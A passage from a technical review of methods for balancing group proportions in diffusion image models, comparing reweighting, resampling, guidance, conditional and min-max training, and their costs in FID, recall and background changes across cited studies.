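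| Conditional training | Group labels | Shares | As usual | As usual | Yes |
| Fine-tuning to fixed proportions | Attribute classifier | Shares | Usually generates images at every step | As usual | After more fine-tuning |
| Selecting finished images | Attribute classifier | Shares | None | 2.5 generations in the 80/20 example | Yes |
| Guidance during generation | Classifier, phrases or example images | Shares | None, or a small extra network | About 2 to 40 times as much | Yes |

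Conditional training gives the network each image's group as an input. The developer then chooses the group for every new image, so half of the requests can be for group B regardless of its share of the training data. This is the simplest way to control proportions if the training images have group labels and the generated images match the requested group.

The equivalent for a text-to-image model is to name a group in each prompt, choosing groups at the target rates. Smith and colleagues tried this in their language-model test, asking for male and female characters equally often. This reduced the gender imbalance, but a substantial part remained.

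Among constraint methods, the specially trained sampler in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* can adapt to new limits without retraining. When the limits changed in the wireless test, it lost less performance than a model trained with a fixed multiplier.

### Combined attributes

The number of groups multiplies when a developer wants to balance several attributes together. Two genders, four racial groups and three age groups make 24 combinations, and $k$ yes-or-no attributes make $2^k$. The table extends the 80/20 example to a collection of 10,000 images with several independent attributes, each split 80/20. The target is an equal share for every combination.

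| Attributes | Groups | Images in the rarest group | Generations per kept image | Effective sample size with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 64% |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 6.3 | 41% |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 15.6 | 26% |
| 5 | 32 | 3 | 98 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | probably none | 9,537 | 1% |

The number of images generated for each one kept is also the weight that each image of the rarest group needs in training. Constrained training has a similar problem, because with three attributes it could need seven minority sets, and a batch of 64 from each would add 448 images to every update. The optimal-control method of Luan and colleagues worked best with about five images per group, so ten attributes would need batches of roughly 5,000 images.

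Balancing each attribute separately requires far fewer constraints, but it can leave the combinations uneven. A model could generate equal numbers of men and women, and of light-skinned and dark-skinned people, while every woman is light-skinned and every man is dark-skinned. Tilting separately for each attribute preserves the base model's association between attributes, as measured by the odds ratio.

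The CelebA shares that Kim and colleagues report for their density-ratio test show how much this matters in a mild case. In the second column, women and men have equal shares, as do people with black hair and people with other hair colors, but the combinations of gender and hair color do not.

| Group | Training data | Each attribute balanced | Combinations balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hair not black | 46.5% | 28.3% | 25% |
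| Men, hair not black | 29.6% | 21.7% | 25% |
| Women, black hair | 11.5% | 21.7% | 25% |
| Men, black hair | 12.4% | 28.3% | 25% |

The second column needs only two constraints, while the last needs three. This difference becomes enormous with many attributes. Smith and colleagues could handle up to 1,000 attributes in their simulation because they set one average per attribute and did not constrain the $2^{1000}$ combinations. The simulated attributes were independent, so the ideal solution also had the right proportion of each combination. Attributes of real people are often associated, so a developer who cares about a particular combination has to set a target for it.

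### Direct comparisons

I found no experiment that compares constrained, reweighted and resampled diffusion models trained on the same images. Khalafi and colleagues compared their constrained models only with an unconstrained baseline, An and colleagues did not test image generation, and Qin and colleagues tested models where the user chooses the class.

Vérine and colleagues come closest to comparing the families of methods. They used FFHQ faces, 44% of them male, and tested two versions of a diffusion model. The table gives their results for one version with men and women in equal shares.

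| Method | FID | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with selected outputs | 2.50 | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| Reweighting | 2.62 | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| Conditional training | 2.85 | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| Min-max training | 2.96 | 86.7% | 85.8% |

The methods ranked in the same order by FID in the other version. Selecting from the unchanged base model gave the best overall score, while reweighting covered the variety of women's faces better. In the other version, reweighting raised recall from 83.6% to 90.4% for women and from 85.8% to 89.8% for men, but precision fell for both. These changes support the distinction between selection, which leaves each group's images as they were, and training, which can improve or worsen them.

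The test provides less evidence about correcting a strong imbalance. At a 44/56 split, the correct weights are about 1.14 and 0.89, so the training methods had little to correct. The evaluation also appears to fix the proportions for every model, so it compares image quality at equal shares but doesn't measure how close each method comes to the target. The researchers used a published base model without training it further, so differences in training could explain part of the results.

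Kim and colleagues' tests also allow a rough comparison of resampling and reweighting, although the tests were not designed for this. Training only on the balanced reference set resembles undersampling. Their "uncorrected" model drew half of its training images from the reference set, which is partial resampling. The table gives FID against balanced data for their harder FFHQ test, where 90% of the biased set showed women.

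| Training method | 500 reference images | 5,000 reference images |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set only | 12.69 | 6.22 |
| Half from each set | 8.59 | 5.75 |
| Plain weighting | 11.68 | 5.60 |
| Time-dependent ratio | 8.06 | 4.83 |

Drawing half from each set should produce about 30% men, while plain weighting aims for 50%. Yet with 500 reference images, drawing half from each set did better, probably because the weights were poorly estimated. The result is therefore not evidence against weights that come from accurate group labels. With 5,000 reference images, plain weighting did slightly better.

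A decisive experiment would train a model with each method on labelled collections split 80/20 and 99/1, using the same minority images and number of updates. It would measure each group's share of the generated images and the recall within each group. By the equivalence argument, the methods should perform almost identically at 80/20. At 99/1, resampling and constrained training should do better than reweighting because their gradients are less noisy.

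## What fairer proportions cost in image quality

Changing a model's group proportions does not have to damage any image. In the 80/20 example, a developer can get an even split by discarding three quarters of group A's images, and the model would have produced the remaining images anyway. The new proportions themselves move the outputs away from the original data. With other corrections, the minority's images may also be poor because the model learned from few examples, images within a group may become more alike, and parts of the picture unrelated to the group may change.

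### Distance from the original data

A 50/50 model is about 0.19 nats from 80/20 data, no matter how good its images are. Vérine and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on FID by scoring the same two base models at two sets of proportions. With the training data's shares (44% men), the models had FIDs of 2.33 and 2.49. With equal shares, these rose to 2.50 and 2.65. The FID for women alone did not change, and the FID for men alone improved slightly, so the overall score got worse only because the mix was further from the training data's.

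That was a shift of six percentage points. The part of FID that compares average features grows with the square of the shift, so moving a group from 20% to 50% could add very roughly 25 times as much, or about four FID points. A developer who wants the new proportions should not count this increase as a loss of quality.

### When balance and FID improve together

Many papers compute FID against a balanced reference set, which turns this penalty into a reward. A test by d'Audiffret and colleagues shows how this can hide damage to image quality. They steered a model trained on CelebA towards equal numbers of faces with and without eyeglasses, using increasingly strong guidance. The table converts their discrepancy scores into shares.

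| Guidance strength | Faces with eyeglasses | FID, balanced reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 16.2 |
| 100 | 19% | 12.1 |
| 200 | 27% | 11.6 |
| 400 | 36% | 15.5 |
| 600 | 39% | 21.2 |

Up to a strength of 200, balance and FID both improved. Beyond 200, the share of images with eyeglasses kept moving towards 50%, which on its own should have lowered FID further. Instead, FID almost doubled, so something else about the images must have got worse. That damage may well have started below 200 but been outweighed by the gain from better proportions.

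Comparing methods that reach the same balance removes most of this effect. In results collected by D'Audiffret and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 120.1 against FFHQ photographs before any correction. The fine-tuned model of Shen and colleagues reduced the gender discrepancy to 0.050, with an FID of 161.5. DiffLens, which edits internal features that it locates with labelled images, reached a similar discrepancy of 0.046 with an FID of 112.8. The fine-tuned model also corrects race, which could raise its FID by moving its output away from the mix of faces in FFHQ, but Debias Anything matched its race balance with an FID of 114.7. The fine-tuned model's large loss of quality therefore seems to come from its method rather than from the proportions.

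Keeping proportions constant across guidance scales can also have little effect on image quality. In *Stay Fair!*, Kim and colleagues found quality comparable to that of ordinary guidance for the two debiased models.

Sometimes the model does improve. Adding reference or minority images gives the network new information, and more training on a neglected group can improve how the model renders it. Image-quality scores computed within each group can confirm this.

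### Learning a group from few examples

A model trained on few images of a group may render that group badly or memorise the training images. Increasing the group's share of the output then shows users more of these poor or memorised images. On CIFAR100-LT, for example, fully balanced resampling made both FID and recall worse.

Guidance has a related problem, because it must turn other images into images of a group that the model rarely generates. In the CelebA tests of d'Audiffret and colleagues, gender started at roughly 57/43, and guidance brought it to almost exactly 50/50 while raising FID only from 6.3 to 6.9. The eyeglasses test started at 7% and needed far stronger guidance, which did the much greater damage described above.

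With text prompts, guidance may fail to reach the target. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Debias Anything reached an average gender split of 51/49 for doctors and 57/43 for firefighters, but only 71/29 for nurses and 77/23 for receptionists. D'Audiffret and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the base model generates male nurses and receptionists. They trained their adapter on images from that model, so its training data also contained very few of them.

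### Variety within a group

Guidance pulls images towards the features that a classifier or text encoder most strongly associates with a group. In sample images from the CelebA-HQ model, steering gender made the faces sharper, but they all faced forward. The diversity term in Debias Anything counteracts this. In five runs per setting on CelebA, it raised the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images, from 6.26 to 6.43 for gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 for eyeglasses. FID improved slightly in the gender test but worsened from 11.5 to 12.4 in the eyeglasses test.

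These Vendi scores cover all the outputs together, so they cannot show whether each group became more varied. A collection in which half the people wear eyeglasses is likely to score higher than one in which 7% do, even if the variety within each group is the same.

Recall for each group is more direct evidence. The table shows Vérine and colleagues' results with each group at its share of the training data. VP and VE are two versions of the diffusion model that add noise in different ways.

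| Training method | Men, VP | Women, VP | Men, VE | Women, VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91.7% | 87.5% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Reweighting | 92.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Conditional training | 91.5% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Min-max training | 86.6% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 88.4% |

Reweighting increased variety for both women and men in both versions. In one version, conditional training reduced variety for women, and min-max training reduced it sharply for men.

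Differences of two or three points in this table may be measurement error. Selecting images to change the gender split should not affect recall within each gender, but for the reweighted VE model, women's recall was 87.2% when the gender shares matched the data's and 90.4% when they were equal.

### Changes to the rest of the picture

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the unintended changes debiasing can cause. For the prompt "face of successful man with his house", earlier debiasing methods made the men more racially diverse, but they also changed the houses, showing some racial groups with poor or deteriorated buildings. The features these methods adjust to change a person's race also affect other things the model associates with race.

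Park and colleagues' own method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), is designed to change only the person. It adds a small network to some of the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to regions of the image. The network predicts where to add a target group's features. For training, they generate 2,000 images per group and mark where the people are. The loss rewards adding the group's features to the person and penalises adding them elsewhere. During generation, the method picks a group at random for each image, so a developer can change the target proportions by changing the probabilities.

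The comparison covers EFA and four earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using prompts for 36 occupations. The imbalance score is 0 for an even gender split and 1 when all images show a single gender, so the original model's 0.71 corresponds to a split of about 86/14. Background change is the perceptual distance between a method's image and the one the original model produces from the same noise. The last column compares each method's images of scenes without people to the original model's images, so it measures change rather than realism.

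| Method | Gender imbalance | Background change | FID, scenes without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | | |
| Concept Algebra | 0.59 | 0.117 | 2.41 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.117 | 1.92 |
| UCE | 0.34 | 0.137 | 11.65 |
| Interpret Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.229 | 15.78 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.23 |

Among the four earlier methods, those that balanced gender better also tended to change the background more. When the researchers strengthened Concept Algebra by naming the two genders, imbalance fell to 0.02, but background change rose from 0.117 to 0.158. EFA avoided most of this trade-off by restricting where the correction acts. However, the test used only images in which the original model had produced a detectable face. Park and colleagues also found that EFA struggles when facial features are unclear.

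Preserving an image's background is a different goal from preserving the distribution of images within a group. Suppose a base model tends to put Black men in front of poorer houses. Selecting more of its images of Black men preserves that association and shows it more often. EFA instead changes the man in the image the model was going to produce and leaves the house as it was. A developer who wants to weaken a stereotype may prefer EFA's result, even though it changes how images vary within the group.

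When d'Audiffret and colleagues raised the share of eyeglasses from 7% to 39%, the gender split went from about 57/43 to 74/26. Some shift is expected if most people with eyeglasses are men. But even if all of them were, the extra eyeglasses alone would have brought men to only about 63%.

A method can score well on similarity to the original image by correcting little, so similarity alone can be misleading. For race, DiffLens kept a similarity of 0.91 but reduced the discrepancy only from 0.558 to 0.401. Debias Anything reached a discrepancy of 0.195 with a similarity of 0.85.

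### Prompt alignment and human judgement

Automatic scores suggest that most corrected models still follow their prompts. In the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt was 0.616 for the original model and between 0.60 and 0.61 for the gender corrections. Park and colleagues found larger losses on captions without people. On their scale, Interpret Diffusion lowered the original model's score from 26.2 to 22.5 when it corrected gender and race together, while EFA left it at 26.2.

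The CLIP score is itself gender-biased. *LightFair* reports that CLIP's embedding of "nurse" lies closer to images of women and that of "CEO" closer to images of men. Replacing some female nurses with equally convincing male ones could therefore lower the score, even though the images still match the prompt.

Human judgements could settle such cases, but the published evidence is thin. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method called DECoDI and gives examples that correct age for CEOs, race for firefighters and gender for nurses. Two people evaluated the debiasing, and the researchers compared their judgements with those of GPT-4o. The sample images keep features such as clothing, pose and background. However, checking whether a correction changed the group doesn't show whether the new image is as good. To test that, people would have to compare images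 of the same group from the original and debiased models without knowing which model made each one.

### Equal quality for every group

Vérine and colleagues damaged generated faces to show how much inequality an overall quality score can hide. In the first collection, they added mild noise to images of both men and women and duplicated some of them. In the second, they added strong noise to images of men and duplicated only images of men. Overall precision was 79% in the first collection and 77% in the second, and overall recall was 60% in both. But in the second collection, recall was 91% for women and 1.5% for men.

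They therefore propose a criterion called equalized generative treatment (EGT), which requires similar quality in every group. It measures quality with an $f$-divergence, a family of distances between distributions that includes KL divergence. If $P_a$ is the real distribution of images in group $a$ and $Q_a$ is the model's, a model satisfies $\delta$-EGT when

$$\big|D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)-D_f(P_{a'}\,\|\,Q_{a'})\big|\le\delta\qquad\text{for every pair of groups } a, a'$$

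The criterion does not cover how often each group appears, so a developer has to set the proportions separately. *LightFair* defines equal quality more narrowly, as images of every group matching their prompts equally well by CLIP score. Identical copies of one good image per group could satisfy that definition but would fail EGT under a divergence that penalises missing variety.

EGT has a price. Let $Q^*$ combine the best available model for each group in the target proportions. Vérine and colleagues prove that any available model with those proportions that satisfies $\delta$-EGT has

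$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\max_a D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a^*)-\delta$$

Overall quality can therefore be at most slightly better than the best achievable quality for the hardest group. For example, suppose the lowest divergence a network can reach is 0.1 for group A and 0.5 for group B. With a 50/50 target, the best average is 0.3. If the two divergences must be equal, A's has to rise to B's minimum of 0.5, so the best average is also 0.5. If they can differ by $\delta=0.1$, A's can be 0.4, and the best average is 0.45.

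In this example, equality makes A worse without helping B. EGT is more attractive when more training could still improve B, for instance because the network has concentrated on A.

### Min-max fine-tuning

A direct approach would add the difference between the groups' divergences to the training loss. This is impractical, because the usual training losses only bound a divergence from one side, and the difference between two such bounds says little about the true difference. Vérine and colleagues instead try to minimise the largest divergence:

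$$\min_Q\max_a D_f(P_a\,\|\,Q_a)$$

In practice, they replace the divergences with denoising losses and train only on the group with the higher loss. They pick that group using a running average of the losses, which gives 90% weight to its previous value and 10% to the new loss. They choose separately at each noise level, which matters because the group with the higher loss can differ between levels.

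The algorithm stops training on A at any noise level where A has the lower loss, so A's images can get worse until the losses meet. The min-max objective does not require this. If B's divergence cannot fall below 0.5, the maximum is the same whether A's is 0.1 or 0.5. As in constrained training, a group may also have a higher loss only because its images are more varied.

The main test used FFHQ and measured quality as the sum of precision and recall. The table gives this sum, in percentage points out of 200, and the FID for each gender, all at the training data's gender proportions.

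| Version and method | Sum, men | Sum, women | FID, men | FID, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP, base model | 186.9 | 184.7 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| VP, reweighting | 187.1 | 186.5 | 3.28 | 2.84 |
| VP, conditional | 188.3 | 183.1 | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| VP, min-max | 183.4 | 183.1 | 3.51 | 3.27 |
| VE, base model | 183.7 | 181.4 | 3.27 | 2.92 |
| VE, reweighting | 184.8 | 182.5 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| VE, conditional | 185.3 | 181.8 | 3.54 | 3.43 |
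| VE, min-max | 186.4 | 185.6 | 3.67 | 3.34 |

Min-max training reduced the gap between men and women from 2.2 to 0.3 points in the VP version and from 2.3 to 0.8 in the VE version. Similar training losses did not guarantee a smaller gap. Conditional training almost removed the difference in loss for VP, but widened the gap in the table to 5.2 points.

Vérine and colleagues describe women as the minority, but by their own figures women make up 56% of FFHQ, so scarcity does not explain the initial gap. Adding precision and recall together can also hide differences that cancel out. In the VP base model, women's precision was 2.0 points higher than men's and their recall 4.2 points lower, so the gap was only 2.2 points. A model that drew one group accurately but with little variety, and the other with more variety but less accuracy, could score as equal.

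### Equality by making the better group worse

A method can satisfy EGT by making the better-served group's images worse, which helps nobody. Min-max training did roughly this in the VP version, where the sum fell by 3.5 points for men and 1.6 for women, so the gap narrowed but both groups were worse off. In the VE version, the sum rose by 2.7 points for men and 4.2 for women, which is what a developer would want.

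The method does less well on FID, which worsened for both genders in both versions, by 0.39 to 0.49. The gap between genders barely narrowed in the VE version. Vérine and colleagues acknowledge that smaller gaps usually mean worse results for the best-served group, and describe the gains as a redistribution of errors. Some of the rise in FID may come from fine-tuning in general, because the base models had no extra training.

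The measured gaps are also about as large as the unexplained variation in recall between samples from the same model, so the VP result is weak evidence that min-max training is better than reweighting. Reweighting cut the gap to 0.6 points, while precision plus recall rose slightly for men and by 1.8 points for women. A developer could prevent a method from closing the gap by making one group's images worse if they also required that no group score worse than it did in the base model. Reweighting met this condition in both versions when measured by precision plus recall, and min-max training met it only in VE. Neither method met it in either version when measured by FID within each gender.
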